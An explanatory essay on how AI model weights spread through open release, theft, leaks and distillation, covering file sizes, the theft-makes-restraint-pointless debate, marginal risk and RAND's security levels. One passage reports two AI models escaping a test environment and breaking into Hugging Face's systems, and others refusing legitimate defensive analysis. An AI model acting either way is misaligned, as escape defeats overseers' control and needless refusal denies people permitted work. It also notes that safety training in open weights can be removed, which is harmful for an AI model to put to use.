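# Weight theft and open release as ways that powerful AI models spread

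## Model weights and how they spread

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They determine what the model produces from a given input, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, cost a great deal to produce and very little to copy. Outsiders can get them if the developer publishes them, someone steals them or they leak. A rival can also reproduce some of a model's abilities by training a new model on its answers. These are all forms of proliferation, the spread of a capability to more actors. People disagree about whether the prospect of theft makes it pointless to withhold weights, and much of the disagreement is about how useful a copy is.

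### What training leaves behind

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. It does this through dozens of layers of multiplication and addition. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds.

A model's weights are random before training. The training software runs a passage through the network, compares the predicted next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Meta's Llama Team trained its largest Llama 3.1 model this way on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Further rounds of training then taught the model to follow instructions, write better code, use tools and refuse some harmful requests.

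A model's refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else it learns, so someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as much easier with open weights than with a model kept on a company's servers. Safeguards outside the weights are even easier to remove. Meta supplies a separate model, Llama Guard, to screen Llama's inputs and outputs, but a person running Llama at home can leave it off.

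### Why the weights hold most of the value

Producing frontier weights takes an enormous amount of computing, a very large body of text, and the accumulated know-how to train at that scale. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. To use the model, someone who has the finished weights needs only its architecture and enough computing to run it, according to RAND, which put the cost of that computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

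By a rough calculation, training a model takes far more computation than generating even a large amount of text with a copy. Engineers usually estimate that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and that running the model takes about two. (A parameter is one learned number, here the same thing as a weight.) For the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the training estimate is 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is the figure Meta reports. Generating a billion tokens with a copy, enough text for several thousand novels, takes about 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, or roughly one part in 47,000 of the training run. The comparison leaves out failed experiments and salaries, so it understates what the copy saves.

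### What else a holder needs

A model's architecture specifies how many layers the network has, how wide they are, and which operations happen in which order. Without it, the weights are just unlabelled numbers. But the architecture takes up very little space compared with the weights, and RAND notes that an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights themselves. A weight file stores numbers in blocks, and the dimensions of those blocks reveal a good deal about the architecture.

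Serving software loads a model's weights into memory and uses them to answer requests. Free programs such as vLLM do this for many published models, but only if someone has added support for the model's architecture. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it contributed code to vLLM because one of the model's new components did not work well with the usual methods of storing and reusing earlier computation. Someone who stole a closed model with an equally unusual design would have to steal its serving code too, or write their own.

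There are smaller problems of the same kind. Moonshot AI warns in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model's output quality can become highly unstable if the surrounding software fails to feed its earlier reasoning back to it. People who download K3 get that warning with the file, but someone who stole a similar model might have to discover the problem on their own.

The remaining requirement is hardware, and how much depends mainly on the size of the file.

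### Working out the size of the file

The sum is short:

file size ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A byte is eight bits, and developers choose how many bits to spend on each parameter. Llama 3.1's largest version has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits, or two bytes, each:

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 billion bytes, or 810 GB

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, a count that Moonshot gives both in its announcement and in the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot stores most of them in a four-bit format, which is half a byte:

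2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 TB

The actual download is a little bigger, at 1.56 TB when the software developer Simon Willison recorded it on the day of release (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Part of the difference comes from the number format, MXFP4, which attaches a shared eight-bit scaling factor to every block of 32 numbers. This raises the size to 4.25 bits per parameter, or about 1.49 TB in total. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot keeps at higher precision, as Meta did with Llama's attention layers when it compressed that model. The formula's estimate is still within about 10 percent of the actual size, and all of K3 fits on one portable drive.

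Anyone who obtains a model's weights can change how many bytes each parameter takes up. NVIDIA distributes the same 405-billion-parameter Llama at four bits per parameter instead of 16, for which the formula gives a little over 200 GB. This compression can reduce quality. Meta's team found that an eight-bit version of Llama answered nearly as well as the original, but without one of the team's adjustments it occasionally produced corrupted text, even though its benchmark scores stayed high.

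A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it, so file size affects how much hardware is needed. In 2024, a machine usually had eight Nvidia H100 chips with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in total. The 810 GB version of Llama does not fit on one such machine, so Meta ran it on 16 chips across two.

Kimi K3 needs a lot of memory but relatively little arithmetic for its size, because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. All 2.8 trillion parameters must be in memory, but only 104 billion are used for any given token, about a quarter as many as Llama uses. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips to serve K3 efficiently, but the model can run on far fewer. The copy of the model card on Dell's page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists a server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible. Eight of those chips hold roughly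 2 TB. Someone with the weights can therefore run K3 privately on one very expensive server, bought or rented, but would need a data centre to serve millions of people.

### Open and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer or the companies that host it, and users send requests to the model over a network.

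Developers of closed models give outsiders different levels of access. Bengio and colleagues distinguish models that outsiders cannot use at all, models available only through a particular app, and models that other software can call through an application programming interface (API). Some developers also let API customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, without giving them the weights.

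Most open-weight models are not fully open source, although journalists often call them that. Developers typically release the weights but withhold the training data and code. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that outsiders then cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The licence may also set conditions. For instance, companies that sell access to AI models need a separate agreement with Moonshot before they use K3 commercially if their group's revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Willison gives Moonshot some credit for saying "open weight" and never "open source". Licence conditions can shape what a law-abiding business does with a model, but they don't technically restrict anyone who has the weights, and Özcan and colleagues judge that developers often have little means of enforcing them.

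### Four routes

A developer publishes a model's weights by letting anyone download them. Theft is copying the weights without permission, whether by breaking in from outside or by abusing a position inside. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an act listed in AGORA, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties".

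A leak occurs when weights or code become public without the owner's consent, whoever caused it. A theft is also a leak if the thief posts the model online, but not if, for example, a spy agency copies the model and keeps it secret. A leak can also happen without a theft, as when an employee puts the file on a public server by mistake.

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The technique is routine. Meta, for example, used its largest Llama model to improve its smaller ones. Owners may also allow outsiders to do it. In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, Willison quotes Meta's announcement that developers could now use Llama's outputs to improve other models. If the owner forbids it, a rival may still be able to collect the outputs through an ordinary paid account.

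| Route | What the recipient ends up with | Who can get it | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The exact weights, usually with code and instructions for running them | Anyone with the storage space | No |
| Theft | The exact weights, perhaps without the code or instructions | The thief, and anyone the thief chooses to share with | Rarely: the owner can close the hole but has no way to recall the copy |
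| Leak | Whatever became public, which may be weights, code or both | Anyone who finds a copy | No, though takedowns slow the spread |
| Distillation | A new model with its own weights, which imitates the original in the areas the outputs covered | Anyone who can collect enough outputs and pay for the training | Only in part: cutting off access stops further collection, but the student model remains |

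The answers in the last column need qualification. After a model is published or leaked, sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers post open models, can delete their copies. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a real barrier for many casual users but a weak one for a determined person, who can find a copy that somebody else saved. Dangerous flaws are also harder to fix in open-weight models. The publisher can release a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one, whereas the host of a closed model can fix it for every user at once.

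Theft is the hardest case to describe because so much depends on the thief. A thief who values secrecy may remain the only new holder for years. But a thief has none of a company's reputational, legal or commercial reasons for restraint. Bengio and colleagues also observe that stolen weights might come without any of the precautions that sometimes go with a planned release, such as testing beforehand or removing hazardous material from the training data.

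In distillation, the recipient trains a student model on the original's outputs and never holds the original itself. The student can differ in architecture and size, and for anything the collected outputs don't cover, it has only what the rest of its training gave it. RAND's study nonetheless covers "mimicry" of weights as well as theft and copying, so comparing estimates of how likely a model is to spread beyond its developer requires checking whether each one counts distillation.

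### Weights, know-how and access

News reports about stolen AI often conflate three things a company can lose: its weights, its know-how, and control over who uses a running model.

Know-how is the knowledge of how to build a model, including the architecture, the training recipe, the mixture of data and which approaches failed. Much of it is short enough to memorize. For example, Meta's researchers ran repeated small-scale experiments to choose Llama's training data, and settled on about 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent non-English text. RAND makes the same point about architecture, and adds that many more people in a company need to know such details than need to be able to copy the weights, which run to terabytes. Companies can route nearly all everyday use of the weights through interfaces that do not allow copying, but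 they have no comparable way to keep researchers from leaving with the ideas they work on.

Knowing how a model was built can be very valuable. Moonshot says changes to architecture, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing power into capability. A competitor that learned those methods could get the same result with about 40 percent of the computing power, if the methods carried over. But it would still need chips, data and months of training before it had a model to run. Someone with the weights can run the model right away, but the weights alone don't give them any particular ability to build the next one.

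Access means being able to send requests to a model that runs on someone else's machines. The provider can log those requests, refuse them or close the account. A stolen password or API key gives only access, even if news reports call the theft a breach of the model. Open models can be accessed this way too. Within hours of K3's release, seven companies were selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price, and their customers did not need to download the 1.56 TB file.

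One way to assess a report that a model has spread is to ask whether the recipient could keep using it after the company cut every connection. Someone with the weights and the means to run them could. Someone who took only training code or research notes would have to train a model first, and someone with only a login would lose access.

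## Stating the claim that theft makes restraint pointless

In July 2024, when Meta released its Llama 3.1 models, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg published a letter in defence of giving such models away. Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway* (2024) reproduces the part about espionage. Zuckerberg wrote that America's adversaries are good at spying, that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", and that most technology companies are far from making it harder. He expected that if all models were closed, a few big companies and hostile governments would have the leading ones, while startups, universities and small businesses missed out.

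Other people have made similar arguments before and since, but their claims differ. Some claim only that thieves can steal a closed model. Others claim that everyone will end up with the model, so publishing it changes nothing. Zuckerberg claims that hostile states will have it anyway, so restraint only deprives everybody else. Each claim needs different evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

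### Closed models can be breached

The most modest claim appears in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July 2026 hosted on Microsoft's website. The signatories write that relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe, because "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect." Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories on 24 July and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. The list has since grown to more than 200 and includes OpenAI and Google, but still not Anthropic. Brookings' commentary *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones.

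Almost nobody disputes that a closed model can be breached. But that would be true even if the chance were tiny, and a release decision depends on how likely a breach is and who the thief would be. The signatories mainly object to officials who treat closed systems as safe by default, and the possibility of a breach is enough to support that objection. They also concede that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

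Much of their case for openness is that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. Brookings gives an example from July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an exploit from launching one. Hugging Face then made progress with a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. This is good evidence that open models are useful to defenders, but it would be equally good evidence if closed models could not be stolen.

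### Everyone will get the model

The boldest claim is that a release adds nothing. It rests on three premises:

1. The weights of a closed model will get out, or someone else will publish an equivalent.
2. Copies will then reach everybody who wants one.
3. This will happen so soon that the delay is worth little.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, argued for the first premise in July 2026. He wrote that a closed model is a few terabytes of data and that one person with access and the wrong goals is enough to leak it, after which "you are back in the situation of open models." He considers leaks more dangerous than open releases because a leaked model could be new and untested, whereas developers release open models after testing them and after similarly capable models have been available through an API for some time.

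Sanfilippo's argument shows that a leak is possible, but not that it is likely. The leaker has to be someone who can copy the weights, and a company can keep the number of such people small. For the weights to spread as widely as an open model's, the leaker also has to post the file publicly, since selling it quietly to one buyer adds only one holder. Sanfilippo doesn't conclude that restraint is pointless. He wants strong common rules for security inside the labs and an international safety organisation that governments recognise, and neither would do much good if nobody could prevent leaks.

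The security engineer Alec Muffett does draw the stronger conclusion. RAND's study starts from the view that protecting weights will become more important as models improve. Muffett replies in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* that it will become less important, and cites three precedents: Unix source code, cryptography, and copied music and films.

Muffett develops only the first. AT&T owned Unix, the operating system that university computers ran, and let universities use the source code for research under severe legal restrictions. People largely ignored the restrictions, and programmers copied and hoarded the code. This went on from about 1975 to about 1995, when Linux, which anyone could read and change, became a credible replacement. Most commercial versions of Unix then died out or survived in niches. Muffett thinks RAND's recommendations would suit a corporate strategy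 document or an HR database, but calls them "utterly useless in the real world" for frontier weights. He thinks the way to compete is to give the technology away and keep innovating faster than everyone else.

The precedents fit model weights less well than they first seem to, because the developer of a closed model sends customers only the model's answers and keeps the weights. AT&T gave its source code to many universities, where plenty of people could print it. Record companies sell copies of their music to millions of listeners, and anyone who understands a published encryption method can write a program that uses it.

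By Muffett's own account, a rival product also put an end to Unix, which had survived two decades of copying. His modern example concerns a rival product too. He marvels that people are running 671-billion-parameter models on $1,500 PCs, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had recently published models of that size when he posted his essay on 30 January 2025, so nobody had to steal them. The essay is decent evidence that competitors catch up with closed products and give the results away, but it is weak evidence about theft.

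The prediction that openness "will eventually win" also gives no timeframe. A developer deciding whether to publish this year needs to know whether others will have an equivalent next month or in five years.

### Rival states will have it anyway

Zuckerberg's version is the strongest of the three. Its premises are:

1. Capable hostile states can steal a closed frontier model, and will.
2. Most other groups will not get the model while it stays closed.
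3. Those other groups, taken together, would do more good than harm with it.
4. Publishing the model would give the hostile states little that they had not already stolen.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, had made much of this argument a year earlier in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay against licensing AI developers. He reasoned that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, so a regulator who insists on safety has to limit the public to narrow services such as ChatGPT. Anyone who wants the full model must then train one, which he estimated would cost about $100 million, or get one "through blackmail, bribery, or theft." He argued that the most powerful technology would therefore belong to the rich and the unscrupulous.

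Howard also calls proliferation "impossible to control", which is hard to reconcile with his fear of concentrated power, because the technology wouldn't stay concentrated for long if control were impossible. He probably means that controls stop everyone except determined people, which is close to Zuckerberg's position.

Several investors have supported the first premise, vividly but with little evidence. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, reports that Andreessen, a venture capitalist, thought a modern-day Rosenberg couple could easily pass the secrets of American AI labs to Beijing. (The United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953 for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.) Elon Musk agreed that a state could easily steal the labs' intellectual property. Andreessen added that OpenAI "must be immediately nationalized",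 then explained that he didn't want this and was mostly mocking closed development. But he skipped the alternative of improving the labs' security. Bad security is a reason to publish only if better security is hopeless or too expensive.

His firm, a16z, went further in *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026), which presents the views of his partner Ben Horowitz. It calls keeping secrets from China a delusion because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. An employee's nationality is not evidence of theft. Even a disloyal researcher can memorise only know-how, and losing that is different from losing a weights file of a terabyte or more.

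The rival-state argument is still strong because it requires only that the most capable attackers succeed, which many people who favour closed weights find plausible. It also identifies a real drawback of restraint. But it implies that withholding weights keeps the model from most people. If startups and universities go without a closed model, so do most criminals and terrorists, and publishing the weights would give it to all of them. Much therefore depends on the third premise, which is about how people would use the model, not about theft.

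The popular slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", which Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, applies the claim to criminals instead of states. This version needs different evidence, because an ordinary criminal is unlikely to break into a frontier lab but can easily download somebody else's open model. The slogan therefore depends on competitors continuing to publish their models.

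The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because a country contains many actors. One Slashdot reader objected that publication would let China's whole software and connected-device industry use a powerful model, whereas stolen models are harder to get and to turn into products. An intelligence service with a secret copy might share it with only a few trusted laboratories.

Zuckerberg has since shifted his emphasis. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, and Fortune (2025) contrasted his new warnings about risk with the "impassioned case" he had made a year before. In August 2026 he published a longer essay calling for superintelligence for everyone. According to Platformer's critical column *Superintelligence is a dragon*, he treats falling behind China as a far greater risk than any other and wants to keep export controls on advanced chips.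 Smugglers get chips past those controls, so he evidently accepts that an imperfect barrier can be worth having.

### The case for imperfect security

Those who would withhold dangerous models don't need to show that a company can protect the weights from every attacker. RAND judged that some attack methods are feasible only for the most capable attackers, so a company's defences could fail against a few states and still stop everyone else.

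Bengio and colleagues accept in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. They write that some developers have committed to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. They also found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that no state has stolen any, because a state that had done so would have good reason to keep it secret. It is better evidence against the claim that stolen models soon reach everyone, because people would notice a stolen frontier model that anybody could download. RAND does count at least one leak, as distinct from a theft, involving a leading model of its time.

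In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues against the view that companies can't protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. He calls people who think this "security doomers", but he finds their view reasonable. Attackers need to succeed only once, and the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost around a billion dollars. Strict security also slows a company down, which is hard to accept when its closest competitor is a few months behind.

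Brundage's answer is for developers to try to protect fewer things. Like RAND, he thinks weights are easier to guard than know-how, and he expects most algorithmic ideas to be too costly to protect. Because weights are large files, a developer could limit what passes through a data centre's cables, and how fast, while customers keep using the model. He wants stealing the weights to cost much more than recreating them.

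Brundage offers nuclear weapons and cryptographic keys as evidence that security sometimes works. The keys are the better comparison because a thief can copy a key, like model weights, without removing it. Some private keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, and their owners routinely keep them safe while people worldwide rely on them. But a key is small enough to sit in one well-guarded device, while a frontier model has to run constantly across many chips. Brundage acknowledges that confidential computing, a set of hardware features that protect data while a chip is using it, did not yet scale to full-size models when he wrote in early 2025. He makes a reasonable case that strong protection is achievable, but he doesn't show that any company has achieved it.

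The other main argument for restraint is that publication is permanent. This matters most when a developer is unsure how likely theft is. A developer that withholds a model can still publish it after learning that rivals had a copy all along, but it cannot undo publication after learning that nobody would have stolen the model.

But waiting also does permanent harm. Sanfilippo argues that slower medical progress means that people die who could have lived. The fact that release can't be undone is a stronger reason for caution the more dangerous the model is. RAND similarly advises developers to decide whether to publish a model by asking whether its risks justify controlling access to it. Once a model is public, guarding any particular copy has no value.

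### Amodei's position on open weights

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the industry letter in late July 2026. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting one to protect its business. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities.

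Like Zuckerberg, he mainly fears hostile states and thinks that open release makes little difference to that danger. But his reason is that an authoritarian government could build its own models and use them for military dominance or repression. He suggests that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. He would respond by restricting chip sales, stopping smugglers and acting against industrial-scale distillation. If he is right, neither publishing American models nor withholding them would do much to reduce the worst danger from states.

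His second fear is misuse by others. He thinks open weights may well be riskier than closed ones in this respect, because safeguards are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw a released model. He argues that banning American businesses from using open weights wouldn't help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

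He also disputes the signatories' view that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defence takes years even in the best case. His best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that rushed out Covid-19 vaccines. Testing might settle how much a model helps an attacker, but it would be less useful for judging how quickly the rest of society could respond.

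Alexander finds Anthropic's position ambiguous. Anthropic supports open models that lack dangerous capabilities, but he says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Strict testing could then block the best open releases without anyone calling it a ban. Both camps also have a financial interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia, which signed the industry letter, sells chips to people who run open ones.

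### Comparing a release with its absence

All these arguments depend on what would happen if the developer held back. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had already proposed a way to make that comparison in February 2024. Their paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, called for judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models, existing technology or some other reference point.

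Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst describes the threat and who would carry it out, asks how much of that risk already exists, and identifies the defences in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

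They also applied the method to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open image models to a particular victim and run many of these models on a phone or laptop. Models were much worse at hacking when they made the first judgement, and someone repeating the analysis today might well reach a different one.

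The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the approach in a July 2024 report. The agency counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds each of the risks from comparable closed models, other technology such as search engines, and open weights already in circulation. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) later described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate openness.

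The theft argument changes what a release is compared with. Zuckerberg wants to compare an open model with a closed one that spies have already copied. That is a fair comparison to propose, but the theft is a forecast, so it needs a probability. It also needs a named group, because a theft that serves one state may do nothing for anybody else. For any group of actors, then:

added access = 1 − q

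Here q is the chance that the group gets a comparable capability by a given date without the release. Publishing adds almost nothing to the group's chance if q is close to one, and accounts for nearly all of it if q is close to zero. The formula assumes that the group can run what it downloads.

Without the release, a group might still get the capability through theft, a leak, distillation or a comparable open model from another developer. Theft here includes receiving the weights privately from a thief, while weights that a thief posts publicly count as a leak. Distillation includes getting an imitation model that someone else trained.

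The few states and companies that can train a frontier model themselves have a further route, and their own programmes belong in q too.

Adding the four chances together would count some outcomes twice, since a group might both steal a model and later download an equivalent. If the routes were independent, the group would go without only when all four failed:

1 − q = (1 − q<sub>theft</sub>) × (1 − q<sub>leak</sub>) × (1 − q<sub>distillation</sub>) × (1 − q<sub>rival</sub>)

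In practice the routes are linked. Poor security, for example, makes both theft and leaks more likely. When routes tend to succeed or fail together, multiplying as if they were independent makes q too high and added access too low. However the routes are linked, q is at least as large as the largest of the four chances and no larger than their sum. One near-certain route is therefore enough to make added access negligible, and for many groups that route may not involve theft.

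In these terms, the industry signatories argue that q<sub>theft</sub> is above zero. Muffett argues that q is close to one for everybody, and Zuckerberg argues that it is close to one for a few hostile states and much lower for most other groups. Who is right can depend on the date chosen, because q is higher for later dates. A group that is sure to have the capability in ten years may have little chance of getting it in the next six months, and restraint still makes a difference during those months. Alexander, for instance, thinks society could use the closed models' lead to prepare for what open models will be able to do.

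Added access measures who gets a capability but not what they do with it, so a hospital and a criminal gang could have the same added access. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks or account for the downsides of not releasing.

NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* expects open models to match the behaviour and performance of leading closed ones within months or years, which is a good reason to include rival open models in q. But q then depends partly on what other developers choose to do. If several of them are about to publish equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its own release adds almost nothing, even though the capability would have stayed scarce if they had all held back. NTIA warns against this reasoning, saying that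 distributing an unsafe open model does not become wise because other systems are equally unsafe.

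## Estimating how hard a theft is

A hobbyist and an intelligence service have very different chances of stealing a closed model, so q<sub>theft</sub>, the theft term in the formula for added access, needs a separate value for each. A common starting point is RAND's 2024 study of weight security, in which Sella Nevo and five colleagues graded attackers and defences on matching five-point scales. Security specialists still use these scales. For a workshop about AI data centres, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, scheduled talks on two standards built on RAND's levels. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework to know-how and kept the same grades of attacker.

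### Five grades of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The others included government security specialists, people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. From these interviews and published cases, the researchers listed 38 attack routes in nine categories. They included a route if they found a real example, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for examples that were still secret.

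Four of the categories cover ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, attacking the system that controls access, and getting around that system. The other five are physical intrusion, compromised suppliers, human intelligence (which includes bribery and extortion), attacks specific to AI, and interception of data or entry to isolated networks.

Each grade of operational capacity (OC) describes a single operation, so the same state could mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. The last two columns of this table show the number of routes that RAND's experts gave more than a 20 percent and more than a 60 percent chance of success, respectively.

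| Grade | Resources for one operation | Typical attackers | Routes above 20% | Routes above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | 10 | 0 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 15 | 2 |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with access | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 29 | 13 |
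| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | 37 | 18 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities | 38 | 29 |

### What the scores measure

The experts' scores run from 1, for a chance of up to 20 percent, to 5, for more than 80 percent. They measure something too narrow to show that a top-priority state operation has 29 good ways to steal a frontier model.

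The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only the protections that nearly everyone has. If a route consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed that the victim had that too. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. Each score covers just one operation. RAND says that the score reflects whoever in the grade is best at that kind of attack, although the note under the table refers to an "arbitrary actor". The difference matters most for OC3, which includes both crime syndicates and lone employees.

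An analyst therefore can't copy a score into the formula as q<sub>theft</sub>. Better defences and the need for further steps would lower the true figure, while repeated attempts would raise it.

The scores are more useful for comparing attackers. RAND counts eight routes as infeasible for OC1 to OC3 (a score of 1) but feasible for stronger attackers. Five of the eight involve physical intrusion or human intelligence. The table also contains a ninth, military takeover, which scores above 1 only for OC5. A company has to defend against all of these routes if it worries about states, but gains little from defending against any of them if it worries only about criminals.

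The table also offers some support for Zuckerberg's low opinion of technology companies' security. Against an average company, a crime syndicate or insider has 13 routes with a better than even chance of making progress.

### Five levels of defence

RAND's benchmark for each security level (SL) is the minimum that a company would probably need to do to stop the attacker grade with the same number. SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using modern commercial platforms sensibly. SL2 is standard good practice, applied everywhere.

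At SL3, a company lets fewer people access the weights, requires them to use software that resists copying, and monitors for insiders. SL4 adds confidential computing and hardware limits on how fast data can leave. At SL5, the company keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when using them in production, and prioritizes security over keeping the service available.

RAND is more tentative about what the higher security levels can achieve. It says that an SL3 system "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations.

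The experts mostly agreed about OC1 to OC3 and what belongs in SL1 and SL2. Some wanted SL3 slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They disagreed much more about state attackers, especially about physical and human methods and how many undisclosed software flaws states have in reserve. For attacks specific to AI, they agreed mainly that nobody knew how feasible these were.

Like Muffett and Brundage, the experts RAND consulted disagreed about guarding weights, but mainly when it came to the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation.

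### What a beatable defence still does

If a company actually reaches SL3 but no higher, hobbyists, freelance hackers, crime syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies and the company's own disgruntled employees will probably fail to steal the model's weights. These groups include many thousands of potential thieves. Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored hacking groups, of which there are probably dozens, may still succeed.

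So q<sub>theft</sub> can be close to zero for most groups but high for a few states, as Zuckerberg assumes. Theft would then give everyone the model only if a thief passed it on.

At SL3, a company also starts to deal properly with Sanfilippo's leaker, the one person with access and the wrong goals. RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or impractical. RAND's compromise is to let most staff use the model only through software that makes the weights hard to copy.

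Better security also forces attackers who could still get through to use scarcer operations. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 standard (OC4) operations a year, but they run only a handful of top-priority (OC5) ones. A state could use a standard operation against a company at SL3. Against a company at SL4, it would probably need a top-priority operation, with ten times as many people and up to 100 times the budget. It would then have to give up some other target, such as a rival's weapons programme.

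Some states might well make that choice. The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group of security specialists from industry and government. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) argues that states would have strong incentives to steal models able to automate AI research. If so, SL4 would protect a company from routine espionage but might not prevent the theft of its most valuable model.

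The argument for impossibility is stronger when it concerns weak points. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo says that computer systems have millions of components, about 98 percent of which their owners have never heard of. Many of these components can each defeat the owner's security if they fail. RAND similarly warns that spending more on software security doesn't make up for a gap in physical security, and that a less secure copy of the weights can undo otherwise comprehensive protection.

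Security therefore makes a theft harder only if it makes the easiest remaining route harder. A company that spends heavily on protecting its main data centre but leaves a second copy of the weights poorly protected has gained almost nothing. This is a good reason to doubt a company's claim that it has reached SL3, but SL3 still has value for a company that does reach it.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

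1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With ten attempts at 5 percent each:

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.40, or 40 percent

If better security reduces the chance per attempt to 1 percent:

1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.10, or 10 percent

The stronger defence cuts the overall risk by about three quarters, but much of that advantage disappears over 100 attempts. The chance of at least one success is over 99 percent with the weaker defence and still 63 percent with the stronger one. To keep the risk at 10 percent over 100 attempts, a company would have to reduce the chance of success per attempt to about 0.1 percent.

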